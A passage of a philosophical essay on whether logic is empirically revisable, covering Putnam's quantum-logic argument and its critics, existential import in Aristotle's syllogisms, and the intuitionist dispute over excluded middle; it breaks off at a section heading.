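Putnam modelled his argument on geometry. Two light rays that pass on either side of a massive star can leave one point and meet again at another. We could keep Euclidean geometry and say that a force bends the rays, or we could say with Einstein that each ray follows the straightest possible path through curved space-time. Physicists chose the second description because it made the whole theory simpler and explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Before this, almost everyone would have thought it obvious that two straight lines can't meet twice. Putnam thought quantum mechanics had put us in the same position with logic. We could keep the distributive law and accept mysterious disturbances whenever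 we measure something, or we could drop it and believe that particles have all their properties all the time. He concluded that "logic is as empirical as geometry".

Putnam's proposal goes well beyond what Quine had argued. Demopoulos (2008), in *Effects and Propositions*, notes that Henri Poincaré, who thought geometry was a matter of convention, also held that physicists could revise it to fit their experiments. So a conventionalist about logic can agree with Quine that logic is revisable. To make a claim that a conventionalist must deny, an empiricist has to show that a logical law can be false of the world. Putnam tried to show this, and in doing so made a claim that people could check.

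Bacciagaluppi divides the proposal into three claims: that quantum mechanics gives us reason to use a non-classical logic, that this logic is the true one for every subject, not only for particles, and that recognising this solves the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. The third mattered most to the analogy, because the improvement in physics was supposed to justify the change in logic.

### Two slits

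Putnam's main example was a beam of electrons that passes through two narrow slits and hits a screen. The electrons land in a single blurred patch when one slit is open, but form alternating bright and dark bands when both are open, even if they arrive one at a time.

Let A and B be the statements that an electron goes through the first slit and that it goes through the second, and let R now be the statement that it lands in some small region of the screen. Putnam considered the electrons that get through with both slits open, and assumed that each goes through A or B, that none goes through both, and that each slit is equally likely. The chance that such an electron lands in the region is then:

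1. P(R given A or B) = P(R and (A or B)) / P(A or B)
2. = P((R and A) or (R and B)) / P(A or B)
3. = [P(R and A) + P(R and B)] / P(A or B)
4. = ½ P(R given A) + ½ P(R given B)

The second line uses the distributive law. The third adds the probabilities of two alternatives that exclude each other, and the fourth follows because A and B are equally likely. The pattern with both slits open should therefore be the average of the two single-slit patterns.

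It isn't. Suppose that, with only one slit open, 10 out of every 1,000 electrons that reach the screen land in a thin strip at the centre, whichever slit it is. The formula gives 10 per thousand with both slits open too. To get the quantum prediction, we add waves before squaring. Let *a* be the height at the centre of the wave from either slit, so that *a*² is the density of electrons there with that slit alone. With both slits open, the density at the centre is

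½(*a* + *a*)² = 2*a*²,

which is 20 electrons per thousand, or twice the average. A little to one side, the wave from one slit has a crest where the other has a trough, and the density is

½(*a* − *a*)² = 0.

Almost no electrons hit a strip of the same width there, although the averaging formula still gives about 10. Experiments agree with the quantum figures. Putnam blamed the second line of the derivation.

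Maudlin thinks this is a plain fallacy. The values that Putnam puts into the last line come from experiments with one slit closed. They show how often an electron lands in the region if it goes through A *while B is shut*. Logic of any kind tells us nothing about what happens when B is open, and as far as logic goes, all the electrons could turn into rabbits. The derivation needs the further premise that an electron going through A behaves in the same way whether B is open or not. (Maudlin also finds the halves in the last line odd, but they are harmless. The calculation concerns electrons that reach the screen, and half of these come through each slit.)

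The pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm rediscovered in 1952, already contradicted the premise. In this theory, every electron goes through exactly one slit, while a wave goes through both and guides the electron. Opening slit B changes the wave and so changes where the electrons that go through slit A land. The theory predicts the same 20 and 0 as ordinary quantum mechanics, and the distributive law holds for the particles throughout.

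Calling the argument a fallacy is a little harsh, because the geometrical argument also depends on extra premises. Mercury's orbit doesn't by itself entail that space-time is curved, and physicists could have kept space-time flat and adjusted something else. Putnam could say that he wanted to keep the premise about the slits, since denying it lets a slit that the electron never enters affect where it lands, and that dropping the distributive law was the better choice. But then he should have shown what we gain by dropping it. Einstein's geometry gives the right figure for Mercury, whereas Putnam's argument, as Maudlin says, was meant to show only that classical logic gives a wrong prediction. It didn't show how quantum logic gives the right one.

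### Dummett and Kripke on reasoning by cases

Putnam described himself as a realist about quantum mechanics, by which he meant here that a measurement reveals a value the system already had. On this view, if we measure the x-spin of our electron and get "up", it was up along x before we measured it. Michael Dummett's "Is Logic Empirical?" (1976), a reply to Putnam's paper of the same name, argues that this realism is incompatible with the failure of the distributive law.

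The electron's spin is up along z, so P is true. Its spin along x is either up or down, and if a measurement merely reveals which, then Q or R is already true. Since P is true as well, either "P and Q" or "P and R" is true. So "(P and Q) or (P and R)" is true, which Putnam denied.

A quantum logician can object that this argument uses P as a premise in each of the two cases, which quantum logic forbids. In quantum logic, whatever follows from Q alone and from R alone follows from "Q or R", but the derivations may not use another premise. Allowing one amounts to assuming the distributive law. This is correct about the formal system, but it doesn't help Putnam much. If one of Q and R is true, then P remains true while we consider which. The restriction makes sense only to someone who thinks that "Q or R" can be true when neither Q nor R is, and Putnam's realism ruled that out.

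Dummett concluded that Putnam had to choose between two options, which Drozdowska (2024) sets out in *Quantum logic and the question of the empiricality of logic*. If Putnam keeps his realism, he still has the classical "or", which is true exactly when at least one side is true, and the quantum "or" only adds to it. Nobody has then given up a law they used to accept, so the parallel with geometry is lost. If he gives up his realism, he may be able to replace the classical "or", but his reason will come from a theory of what statements mean, so he could no longer claim to have discovered something about the world.

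Saul Kripke criticised Putnam in lectures in 1974, but his text, *The Question of Logic* (Kripke 2024), did not appear until fifty years later. He argues that rejecting the distributive law leads to contradictions and undermines basic patterns of reasoning. If space is divided into regions, then on Putnam's view a particle with a known momentum is in one of them, but for each region, it is a contradiction to say that the particle has this momentum and is in that region. Anyone who goes through the regions one at a time will therefore rule them all out and conclude that the particle is nowhere. Putnam had to say that this reasoning is mistaken, although people commonly reason by elimination, as detectives do, or children looking for a lost shoe.

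According to Drozdowska, Kripke distinguished logic, the reasoning that everyone does, from the many formal systems that logicians build to describe it. People can invent new connectives and study their laws, and they can discover that a formula they took for a logical law is not one. But he thought they make such discoveries by reasoning, not by experiment. His better-known claim, that nobody can adopt a logic as one adopts a scientific hypothesis, does not depend on the details of quantum mechanics.

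### Nine quantities that cannot all have values

Putnam wanted every measurable quantity to have a definite value at all times. But Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker had proved in 1967 that, for any system whose Hilbert space has more than two dimensions, nobody can assign a value to every quantity at once while respecting the mathematical relations between quantities that can be measured together. The proof doesn't apply to our single electron because its spin space has only two dimensions.

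Two electrons are enough, and Asher Peres and David Mermin later found a version of the proof that takes only a few lines. Write x₁ for the spin of the first electron along x, counting up as +1 and down as −1, and use y, z and the subscript 2 in the same way. A product such as x₁z₂ is a quantity that is also either +1 or −1. Arrange nine quantities in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
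| z₂ | z₁ | z₁z₂ |
| x₁z₂ | z₁x₂ | y₁y₂ |

Physicists can measure the three quantities in any one row together, or the three in any one column. According to quantum mechanics, the three results in each row always multiply to +1. The results in each of the first two columns also always multiply to +1, but those in the last column always multiply to −1. Suppose that all nine quantities have values before anyone measures them. Multiplying the nine values row by row gives +1, but multiplying them column by column gives −1. The product of the same nine numbers must be the same either way, so no such set of values exists.

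A quantum logician can resist even this. "Each quantity is +1 or −1" amounts to nine "or" statements, and the distributive law is needed to infer from them that one of 2⁹ = 512 possible lists of values is correct. The proof shows that every one of these lists is impossible. Someone who rejects the distributive law can accept the nine statements without inferring that one of the lists is correct. Putnam can then still say that each quantity has a value, but this no longer implies what he wanted from the logic, that there are values for the measurements to reveal.

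Bacciagaluppi finds the same slip in the 1968 paper. Putnam took the truth of a long quantum "or" statement, which lists every possible value of a quantity, to show that the quantity has one of those values. In the standard semantics for quantum logic, such a statement can be true when none of its parts is, though logicians had not fully worked out that semantics when Putnam wrote. Demopoulos argues that the proposal was a hidden-variable theory after all, because Putnam held that a system either has or lacks a property even when nobody tests for it. Putnam probably didn't notice this because he associated hidden variables with the special forces he thought such theories used to explain how measurements disturb a system. To fit Kochen and Specker's result, the hidden values must depend on what else is being measured, and Bacciagaluppi notes that further proofs show that such versions must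 involve influences at a distance.

### Oscar and the polarising filters

Putnam tried again in *How to Think Quantum-Logically* (1974), with a particle called Oscar. Oscar has a position and a momentum, but for any particular position and momentum, it is a contradiction to say that Oscar has both. Finkelstein had explained such cases by allowing an "or" statement to be true when none of its parts is true. Putnam couldn't do that, since he wanted Oscar to have some particular position for a measurement to find. As Maudlin reads the paper, Putnam therefore kept the classical "or" and changed "and", so that two statements can each be true although their conjunction is not. Maudlin says he cannot make sense of this, and it is hard to see what more Putnam thought Oscar would need, beyond having a position and having a momentum, in order to have both.

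Putnam's last version of the proposal, in *Quantum Mechanics and the Observer* (1981), is the clearest. It allows two kinds of conjunction. People may assert two true statements one after the other even if they belong to different "frames", but they may join them with "and" only if they belong to the same one. In Putnam's example, a shutter in front of a particle source opens briefly, and a flash then appears at some spot on a screen. We know that a particle left at the first time and reached that spot at the second. No quantum state would have made both certain in advance, so their quantum conjunction is always false, and yet we know both. Maudlin explains that Putnam had switched from talking about truth to talking about prediction. Both statements are true, but they can't both be useful for predicting what the particle will do. That claim about prediction may be right, but it is compatible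 with classical logic, and we can still introduce a connective that forms a true sentence exactly when both statements are true.

Maudlin also has an experimental objection to the idea that measurements only reveal what was there. When ordinary light reaches a filter that passes only horizontally polarised light, half of it gets through, and a vertical filter behind the first stops all of that half. If a third filter, turned to 45 degrees, is placed between the two, half of the horizontally polarised light passes it, and half of that passes the vertical filter, so an eighth of the original light reaches the far side. A vertical filter would have stopped every photon that arrived at the middle filter, but it stops only half of those that leave it, so the middle filter changes the photons.

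Putnam gave up quantum logic in the 1990s. Maudlin and Bacciagaluppi both cite his 1994 reply to the philosopher of physics Michael Redhead. By then he shared the common view that quantum logic would not solve the puzzles of quantum mechanics, even if there were other grounds for it. Horvat and Toader (2023), in a paper also called *Quantum logic and meaning*, add that he had come to think realists about quantum mechanics do not need it. He later turned to theories that keep classical logic and change or supplement the physics. Williamson, in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, dates the retraction to a 2005 paper and notes that Putnam's reasons were not Kripke's. Putnam could conclude that quantum logic did not solve these puzzles without concluding that logic can't be revised.

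### Whether "or" still means "or"

Putnam always insisted that dropping the distributive law "is not changing the meaning of the logical connectives". He argued that "straight line" kept its meaning when Einstein applied it to paths in curved space-time, because those paths have so many of the old properties. The quantum connectives, he argued, likewise share most of their properties with the classical ones. Bacciagaluppi describes a way to make this case. In both logics, "P or Q" is the strongest statement that follows from P and also follows from Q, and "P and Q" is the weakest statement that implies both. We could then say that the words have always meant this, and that physicists discovered that the logical relations between statements about our world differ from what everyone had assumed.

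Hellman wanted an argument against this that relied as little as possible on the vague notion of meaning. He used the idea of a truth-functional connective, one for which the truth or falsity of the parts determines that of the whole. His principle was that two connectives can mean the same only if both are truth-functional and have the same truth table, or neither is truth-functional.

If we count every statement that is not true as false, the quantum "or" fails this test for the electron that is up along z. Q and R are both false, and "Q or R" is true. But "Q or Q" is false, because it corresponds to the same line as Q. So an "or" statement with two false parts can be either true or false. Negation fails too. "The spin is down along z" and Q are both false, but the negation of the first is true, while the negation of Q is R, which is false.

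These results cover one way of assigning truth values, and Hellman needed something more general. He proved that if the quantum "not" is truth-functional, then the quantum "and" and "or" are not. Horvat and Toader point out that Putnam could still reply that only "not" has changed its meaning, and "not" doesn't occur in the distributive law. They answer that "and" must have its classical truth table, because in quantum logic P and Q together imply "P and Q", which in turn implies each of them. But David Malament proved that at most one of the three connectives can be truth-functional. So "or" isn't, and on Hellman's principle the quantum "or" means something different from the classical one.

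Even this depends on how we define a valid argument. Horvat and Toader assume at first that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever *each* premise is true. If we require instead that the conclusion be true whenever the *conjunction* of the premises is true, then each quantum connective is truth-functional under at least one way of assigning truth values, and each classical connective fails to be truth-functional under at least one. The connectives then no longer differ when we compare them one by one, and the argument fails. The second definition is somewhat awkward, since it applies only to finite sets of premises in languages that have a word for "and".

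Hellman's principle seems to me the weaker point. A defender of Putnam might say that truth-functionality is one of the things we used to believe about "or", just as we used to believe that two straight lines can't meet twice.

A defender who takes this line gives up some of the obvious reading of "or", but Einstein did the same with "straight".

### Proving the failure in classical logic

Birkhoff and von Neumann's result is ordinary mathematics, and mathematicians use the distributive law all the time. The philosopher Ian Rumfitt used this to argue that nobody could rationally give up the law because of the proof that it fails in quantum mechanics, since that proof either relies on the law or is unsound. If it relies on the law, anyone who accepts its conclusion has to stop trusting the proof.

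*Distribution can be Dropped* (2024) replies that the circularity disappears if we choose a suitable semantics for quantum logic, and that a slight modification of standard quantum mechanics makes the proof sound. It concludes only that a quantum logician can rationally decide against classical logic, not that they have to. Horvat and Toader's argument about meaning would also remove the circularity, though in a way Putnam would not have welcomed. If the quantum "or" differs in meaning from the classical one, then the mathematicians use one law and refute a different one.

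Williamson raises a related difficulty for anyone who criticises classical logic but exempts mathematics. Physicists apply mathematical theorems by substituting physical quantities for the variables, and if the distributive law is unreliable for those quantities, the theorems may be too. So the critic has to work out how much of mathematics still holds in the new logic. Putnam left this task out of his comparison with geometry. Einstein could use the same algebra and logic as Newton, whereas a physicist who really dropped the distributive law would have to check the mathematics that had led her to drop it.

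### Logic in many worlds

Bacciagaluppi accepts the first of Putnam's three claims, because quantum logic is well suited to statements about quantum tests and its use there is unobjectionable. He rejects the third. The second claim, that quantum logic is the true logic for everything, seems to him to depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

Anyone who claims that the quantum "or" is the only one we have must explain why classical logic has worked so well. For cats and pointers, the quantum "or" would have to behave classically, so that a true "or" statement always has a true part. But in textbook quantum mechanics, a cat whose fate depends on an atom ends up in a superposition, and "the cat is alive or the cat is dead" is then true in the quantum sense although neither half is true.

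In the pilot-wave theory, the cat is alive or dead because its particles are always in one arrangement or another, so classical logic applies from the start. In spontaneous collapse theories, superpositions of large objects vanish at random almost immediately. The cat is alive or dead because one of two random events has happened, which is again a classical "or". In both theories, people may use quantum logic alongside classical logic, but quantum logic doesn't explain why classical logic works.

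The remaining possibility is the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. On this view, the superposition never vanishes, but its parts soon stop interfering with each other, which physicists call decoherence. Each part then behaves like a separate world, in which the cat is definitely alive or definitely dead. Bacciagaluppi thinks the classical "or" therefore emerges, in a real sense, from the quantum one. An "or" statement can be true even if neither of the statements it joins is true while the parts of the superposition still interfere, but it behaves classically for all practical purposes once they stop. A believer in many worlds could therefore hold that quantum logic is basic and that everyday reasoning is a very good approximation to it.

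He doesn't say that she must, so his claim is much weaker than Putnam's. The many-worlds interpretation makes the same predictions as the pilot-wave theory, provided the latter's particles are distributed in the usual way. So no ordinary experiment can decide between a theory that allows the revision and one that does not. Bacciagaluppi compares this to the choice between a curved space-time and a flat one with an extra field, and says that experience alone cannot force anyone to revise their logic. The revision thesis, as stated earlier, requires that empirical grounds alone could make revising logic rational. Quine might answer that choosing the simpler of two theories with the same predictions is part of ordinary scientific method, but an apriorist need not agree that the choice is empirical.

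### Weaker empirical claims

Some recent defenders still think physics can bear on logic, but they don't ask anyone to give up classical logic. Drozdowska accepts most of what Dummett and Kripke said against Putnam, but she points out that physicists needed experiments to find out that the states of very small objects combine like vectors and not like members of sets. They discovered a domain in which a supposed law of logic can't be applied, even if it holds elsewhere. She concludes that different logics suit different subjects.

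The first part of this is hard to deny. If the world had been as Newton thought, statements about what a system is certain to do when tested would have obeyed the distributive law. It is less clear whether a law of *logic* has failed. A mathematician who finds that the result of combining rotations depends on their order has not refuted the law that a × b = b × a for numbers, because she was using "×" for a different operation. Drozdowska's pluralism also faces the earlier difficulty about arguing from dial readings to conclusions about particles.

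Allen Stairs has looked for a position between Putnam's and Kripke's for most of his career. In *Quantum Logic, Realism, and Value Definiteness* (1983), he still thought that a realist quantum logic was the best hope for making sense of quantum mechanics, but he doubted the usual version. In *Could logic be empirical?* (2016), he suggests that logic could be broadly a priori while empirical findings still bear on our views about the logical structure of the world. One of his examples, according to Drozdowska, is the debate about statements concerning the future. Whether "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true or false may depend on whether the future is settled, and physics may bear on that question. On this view, we work out the possible structures by reasoning, and experience helps to show which of them the world has. This will disappoint an empiricist who wants the confirmation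 thesis, because it leaves logic with a source of support other than science.

Maudlin draws a much stronger conclusion from Putnam's failure. He argues that experience can correct geometry because geometry describes physical space and time. The logical connectives have no physical counterpart, so no change of logic could improve physics. He may be right, but one abandoned research programme is not much evidence for this conclusion. Bacciagaluppi describes theories, more general than ordinary quantum mechanics, in which some quantities never enter into superpositions. If measuring instruments were made of such quantities, the quantum "or" would provably behave classically for them and non-classically for particles. Our world is probably not like that, but Putnam would have had a better case if it were.

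Even there, Putnam would have needed a reply to Dummett. A classical "or" statement is true when at least one of its parts is true. As long as people understand that explanation, they can use the classical "or" in any world, and the distributive law will hold for it. The best reply, which Bacciagaluppi finds more or less in the work of Michael Dickson, is that a classical "or" between two quantum statements has no physical significance, because no possible test corresponds to it. But the classical "or" of Q and R means only that the electron's state lies on one line or on the other, and most people would think they understood this before asking how to test it. To persuade them otherwise, a quantum logician would need to argue that a statement with no test of its own has no meaning, and no measurement on an electron could establish that.

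## Existential import and excluded middle: revisions argued for without experiments

Logicians were giving up rules of inference long before anyone proposed to do so because of quantum mechanics, and their reasons usually had nothing to do with measurements. Aristotle and his successors accepted a pattern that medieval students learned under the name Darapti:

- All M are P.
- All M are S.
- So some S are P.

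If all whales are mammals and all whales live in the sea, then some things that live in the sea are mammals. Few people would object to this example, but this pattern of inference is invalid in the logic that descends from Frege. Frege's logic kept excluded middle, which the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer began to argue against in 1908.

### Horned horses

In Frege's logic, "all M are P" means "for everything there is, if it is M, then it is P", and an "if" statement of this kind is false only when its first half is true and its second half false. "Some S are P" means that at least one thing is both S and P. Now let M be unicorns:

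- All unicorns have horns.
- All unicorns are horses.
- So some horses have horns.

There are no unicorns, so "if it is a unicorn, it has a horn" is true of everything. Both premises are therefore true, but the conclusion is false because no horse has a horn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* adds that "no unicorns have horns" is also true on this reading. In modern logic, "all A are B" and "no A are B" conflict only if at least one A exists.

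Kurt Gödel taught this to students at the University of Notre Dame, near South Bend, Indiana, in 1939. *Logic Lectures* (Adžić and Došen, 2017) contains his course notes. For M he chose "president of America born in South Bend", which applied to nobody. By his count, four of the nineteen Aristotelian patterns fail for such terms. Adding the premise that at least one M exists makes Darapti valid again.

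Gödel gave two main reasons for letting logic cover terms that apply to nothing. If logicians exclude these terms, whether an inference is valid can depend on where a president was born, and he thought logic should not depend on such facts. He gave more weight to the second reason, that people often have to reason with a term before they know whether it applies to anything. For example, to prove that no algebraic equation has π as a root, a mathematician supposes that one does, works out the consequences, and learns only at the end that the term "algebraic equation with root π" is empty. A university may also have a rule about students who have taken an examination ten times, whether or not there are any.

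Neither reason is an observation, and the one about presidents is almost the opposite of an empiricist's reason, because Gödel wanted a logic that people could use without first checking whether a predicate applies to anything. But he did not accuse Aristotle of an error. "I don't say that it is false to exclude them", he told his students, only that it brings needless complications. His own system still assumed that the world contains at least one thing, so that "everything is F" implies "something is F".

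### Whether anyone refuted Aristotle

Bertrand Russell thought that traditional logic was mistaken. *Did Aristotle have a Doctrine of Existential Import?* (Yi, 2025) illustrates the modern objection with centaurs. There are no centaurs, so "some centaur does not live in Athens" is false. Its contradictory, "every centaur lives in Athens", must therefore be true. But "some centaur lives in Athens" is false, so "every" does not imply "some", an implication on which the syllogism Darapti depends.

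This refutes Aristotle only if he meant by "every" and "some" what Russell meant, and historians disagree about what he meant. Jan Łukasiewicz held that Aristotle allowed no empty terms in his logic. If so, the rule does not apply to arguments about unicorns. Others think that for Aristotle, affirmative statements imply that their subjects exist and negative statements do not. On this reading, "all unicorns have horns" is false, and its contradictory, "some unicorn does not have a horn", is true because there are no unicorns. That sounds odd in English, although "not every unicorn has a horn" sounds a little better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997), logicians treated negative statements this way for most of two thousand years.

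Yi rejects both readings. Aristotle thought a syllogism could demonstrate that a goat-stag is an object of knowledge as something that does not exist. If he also accepted the step from "every" to "some", he must have thought that some goat-stag is an object of knowledge, even though he knew there were none. Yi concludes that for Aristotle even "some" did not imply existence. On this reading, the lack of horned horses would not make "Some horses have horns" false.

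Whichever of these readings is right, unicorns do not make the premises true and the conclusion false in Aristotle's sense of "all". The change looks more like a new translation of "all" than the refutation of a rule. *On the Aristotelian Square of Opposition* takes roughly this view. It finds no logical fault in the old system and treats existential import, or whether "all S are P" implies that there are any S, as a question about what "all" means. Schang, Englebretsen and Castro-Manzano (2022), in *The Forms of Categorical Proposition*, describe two ways for a modern logician to keep the old inferences. She can consider only interpretations on which every term applies to something, or consider all interpretations and write the claim of existence into the sentences. They prefer the second, because they think a truth of logic should hold under every interpretation. On their approach, one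 version of Darapti is valid and another is not, and logicians before Frege need not have been wrong about either.

Graham Priest sees the history of logic as a series of changes of theory. His 2014 chapter *Revising Logic* (not the 2003 dissertation of the same title) divides Western logic into three great periods: ancient Greece, the medieval universities, and the time since the late nineteenth century. He separates the logic that people teach (*logica docens*) from the logic they use (*logica utens*) and from what really follows from what (*logica ens*). He argues that logicians revise the logic they teach by the ordinary methods of choosing a theory, and that people can then change their reasoning to match. Kant had said in his lectures that logic had gained little in content since Aristotle and needed no new inventions. The Oxford University Press blog's *The enduring evolution of logic*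 (2016) calls Kant notoriously wrong, and points out that "classical" logic conflicts with parts of both Aristotle's logic and the Stoics'.

Priest (2016), in *Logical Disputes and the a Priori*, also insists that people can change their theory of what a word means without changing what it means. If so, Aristotle and Frege may have held rival theories of the same word. Suppose a landlord with no tenants says that all his tenants have paid. Some listeners will think his statement is false, and others that it is true but misleading. Linguists would find out who is right empirically, by studying how English speakers use "all", but they would learn only which rule fits the English word. Once we have fixed a meaning for "all", we don't need to study speakers to see whether Darapti is valid for it.

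### Two proofs about irrational numbers

The dispute about excluded middle is harder to treat as a matter of translation, because it affects what mathematicians count as a proof. A rational number is a ratio of two whole numbers, such as 3/4, and √2 is not rational. Can an irrational number raised to an irrational power be rational? There is a well-known classical proof that it can:

1. √2^√2 is either rational or irrational.
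2. If it is rational, it is an example, because √2 is irrational.
3. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2. The result is (√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2, which is rational, so this is an example.
4. Either way, there is an example.

Line 1 is an instance of excluded middle. The proof doesn't show which pair of numbers is the example. Brouwer's followers, known as intuitionists, don't accept it because they think that to prove there is a number of some kind, we must be able to produce one.

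Mathematics and Computation's *Constructive gem* (2009) reaches the same result without excluded middle. Take √2 and 2log₂3, where log₂3 is the power of 2 that equals 3. Then

√2^(2log₂3) = (√2²)^(log₂3) = 2^(log₂3) = 3.

The exponent 2log₂3 is irrational. If it were m/n for some positive whole numbers m and n, then 2^m would equal 3^(2n), and an even number would equal an odd one. Intuitionists accept this proof by contradiction because they think that proving "not P" means showing that P leads to a contradiction. They object only to proving P by showing that "not P" leads to one.

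In fact √2^√2 is irrational, by a theorem that Rodion Kuzmin proved in 1930. So the classical proof needed excluded middle only because its reader might not know this. *Constructive gem* recommends constructive reasoning as the default, on the ground that it gives simpler and more concrete mathematics. It does so here but not everywhere. For example, there is no constructive proof of the usual form of the intermediate value theorem, that a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must equal zero somewhere.

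In a comment on the same post, Robert Harper salvages a good part of the classical argument. Suppose that every irrational power of an irrational number were irrational. Then √2^√2 would be irrational, and so would (√2^√2)^√2, which is 2. So *not every* such power is irrational. An intuitionist can accept this but won't infer from it that *some* such power is rational. The mailing-list post *Intuitionists and excluded-middle* defends classical existence proofs partly because they can refute general hypotheses. Harper's argument refutes the hypothesis in this case without excluded middle, so the example gives that defence little support. The post's better point is that a theorem can be useless and still be true.

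An intuitionist does not claim to have found a counterexample to excluded middle, and no experiment could give her one, because her own logic rules it out. Suppose "P or not P" were false for some statement P. If P were true, "P or not P" would be true as well, so P cannot be true. But then "not P" is true, which makes "P or not P" true after all. She accepts every step of this argument, so she never denies an instance of the law, but she declines to assert the instances she can't establish.

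### Brouwer on mathematical construction

Brouwer thought that mathematics consists of constructions that people carry out in their minds, and that a mathematical statement is true only if someone has a construction that proves it. On this view, to prove "P or Q" we have to prove P or prove Q. Excluded middle then means that every mathematical question can be settled. For a finite collection, we can often settle a question by checking the members one at a time. Brouwer thought that mathematicians had extended the law from finite collections to infinite ones without noticing that this justification no longer applied.

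One of Brouwer's examples was whether the digits 0123456789 ever occur in that order in the decimal expansion of π. Nobody knew, so in his view nobody was entitled to assert that they either do or do not. In 1997 Yasumasa Kanada found them by computer, a little over seventeen billion digits in. Brouwer would then have accepted this instance of the law of excluded middle, since someone had established one side of it, but he could have made the same objection using a longer string that nobody had found.

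Most mathematicians would reply that the definition of π fixes all its digits, whether or not anyone works them out, so "it occurs or it does not" was already true when Brouwer asked, before Kanada found the string. Brouwer could agree that any particular digit is settled, because there is a method for calculating it, but he denied that the digits form a completed infinity that a statement could be true or false of. More computing won't resolve that disagreement. David Hilbert replied by pointing to what mathematicians would lose. He compared a mathematician without excluded middle to an astronomer without a telescope or a boxer forbidden to use his fists. The loss is serious if the lost theorems are true, but Brouwer didn't think their proofs gave anyone reason to believe them.

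A classical mathematician can also agree with Brouwer that "P or not P" is sometimes unjustified in his sense, in which it means that people can prove P or refute it. She can still accept the law of excluded middle in her own sense of "or" and "not". To make her give it up, Brouwer would have to show that her sense is defective, and his account of mental constructions is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share it.

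### Dummett on meaning and use

Michael Dummett, who also criticized Putnam on quantum logic, tried to show that the classical sense is defective. In a 1975 paper he defended intuitionistic logic with a theory of meaning. He argued that a speaker's understanding of a sentence must show in how she uses it, because otherwise nobody could teach her the sentence or tell whether she had learned it. She can show that she understands "it is raining" by saying it when she sees rain. But "Jones was brave" might be said of a man who died without ever having been in danger. If this could be true although nobody could ever find out, it is hard to see how a speaker could show that she knows what would make it true.

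Dummett concluded that to understand a sentence is to know what would establish it, not to know a condition that might hold undetectably. On this view, nothing may establish either "Jones was brave" or "Jones was not brave", so we have no right to insist that one of them is true. The argument therefore threatens excluded middle well beyond mathematics. Williamson, whose doctoral work Dummett supervised for a year, recalls that some of his Oxford contemporaries adopted intuitionistic logic under Dummett's influence, or were sure they had. Williamson was never tempted, because he was a realist and the philosophical case did not convince him.

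The main reply to Dummett is that people understand sentences by understanding the words in them. A speaker shows that she understands "brave" by applying it to people she has seen in danger, and she shows that she understands "was" and "not" in thousands of other sentences, so she needs no extra ability to understand "Jones was brave". Dummett could answer that her behaviour in all these cases fits his account of what the words mean as well as it fits the classical one. That may be so, but then her behaviour doesn't decide between the two accounts, and he needed to show that it rules out the classical one.

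### What revisability establishes

Without mentioning physics, Brouwer objected to excluded middle decades before Quine used it as his example of a law that might be revised. Paradoxes such as the liar have also led logicians to propose changes to logic without experiments. So a rule can be open to revision and still be a matter for a priori argument. A rule is revisable if someone could have good reason to give it up, but it is *empirically* revisable only if observations could provide that reason. The revision thesis requires that every rule be empirically revisable, but the disputes over Darapti and excluded middle show at most that some rules are revisable.

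They do count against an apriorist who thinks that logic rests on truths so obvious that nobody could come to doubt them. Wright calls this picture "logical Euclideanism", and Priest objects that theories in logic have been adopted and abandoned like any others. But a rule can be strongly a priori without being certain, because being strongly a priori only means that sensory evidence cannot refute it. Someone could think excluded middle strongly a priori and then lose confidence in it after reading Brouwer. Even Priest allows that some judgements about validity are a priori in one sense. People can see that "John is in Italy" follows from "John is in Rome" and "if John is in Rome, he is in Italy" without observing John, Rome or Italy. He adds that such judgements are still open to revision and are not a foundation for everything else.

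Read (2018), in *Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic*, makes a related distinction, drawing on the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos. Augustin-Louis Cauchy claimed that when a series of continuous functions converges, its limit is continuous, but other mathematicians found series for which this fails. Lakatos called such counterexamples "quasi-empirical". They refute a general claim much as a black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but finding them requires no observation. Read thinks logicians correct their theories the same way. He is willing to call logic a posteriori, in the medieval sense of reasoning from effects back to their causes, but he denies that this makes it empirical.

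Empiricists can answer that, given holism, no considerations are purely a priori. Scientists also change theories without new observations. On the traditional account, as Priest notes, the systems of Copernicus and Ptolemy fitted the data about equally well and Copernicus's was simpler, but nobody infers from this that astronomy is a priori. Gödel also wanted to avoid complications, and the indirect proofs he sought to protect belong to mathematics that physicists rely on. Dummett's premises about how people learn a language look like claims that a psychologist could test.

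An apriorist should probably concede that Dummett's argument isn't wholly independent of experience. The comparison with astronomy is less convincing. Copernicus and Ptolemy both had to fit the recorded positions of the planets, and different records could have ruled out either system. It is hard to think of an observation that would have ruled out Frege's reading of "all". If explorers found a unicorn, Darapti would still be invalid on that reading, because M could be griffins. An empiricist may reply that the link to observation is very indirect and runs through the success of science as a whole. But this is the confirmation thesis, and these cases can't support it if she has to assume it to call them empirical. Williamson agrees with her that logicians choose their theories much as scientists do, but he counts anything people know as evidence, whether or not they learned it from experience.

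Holism also makes it awkward for an empiricist to claim Dummett's argument as an example of reasonable revision. Dummett saw that the argument would fail if sentences had meaning only as parts of a whole language. Mathematicians' use of excluded middle would then help determine what they mean by "or" and "not", so nobody could criticise that use for going beyond what they mean. Quine was a holist about meaning as well as evidence. An empiricist who follows him on both can say that Dummett's reasons for revising logic were partly empirical, but must also accept that they were bad.

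## Universal instantiation: whether a person can take up a new basic rule

In his 1974 lectures, Kripke argued that some rules of logic are so basic that a person who lacked them could not acquire them by accepting them as hypotheses, and that talk of "adopting" a logic is therefore confused. This difficulty doesn't arise for a mathematician who sides with Brouwer, because she gives up some inferences without having to learn new ones.

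Kripke was arguing against Quine's remark that logical laws are just further statements of the system. Suppose a man believes that all ravens are black but doesn't see that anything follows about the raven in a closed box. On Quine's picture he seems to be missing a belief, so we tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He believes us but still has no opinion about the raven, because he now has two general statements and can't apply either of them to a particular case. Kripke concluded that if the law of universal instantiation is a hypothesis, "its scientific fertility is zero", since it does not lead to a single prediction. Carroll's Tortoise got stuck in much the same way, though the man, unlike the Tortoise, is trying to cooperate.

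### Harry and the talking animals

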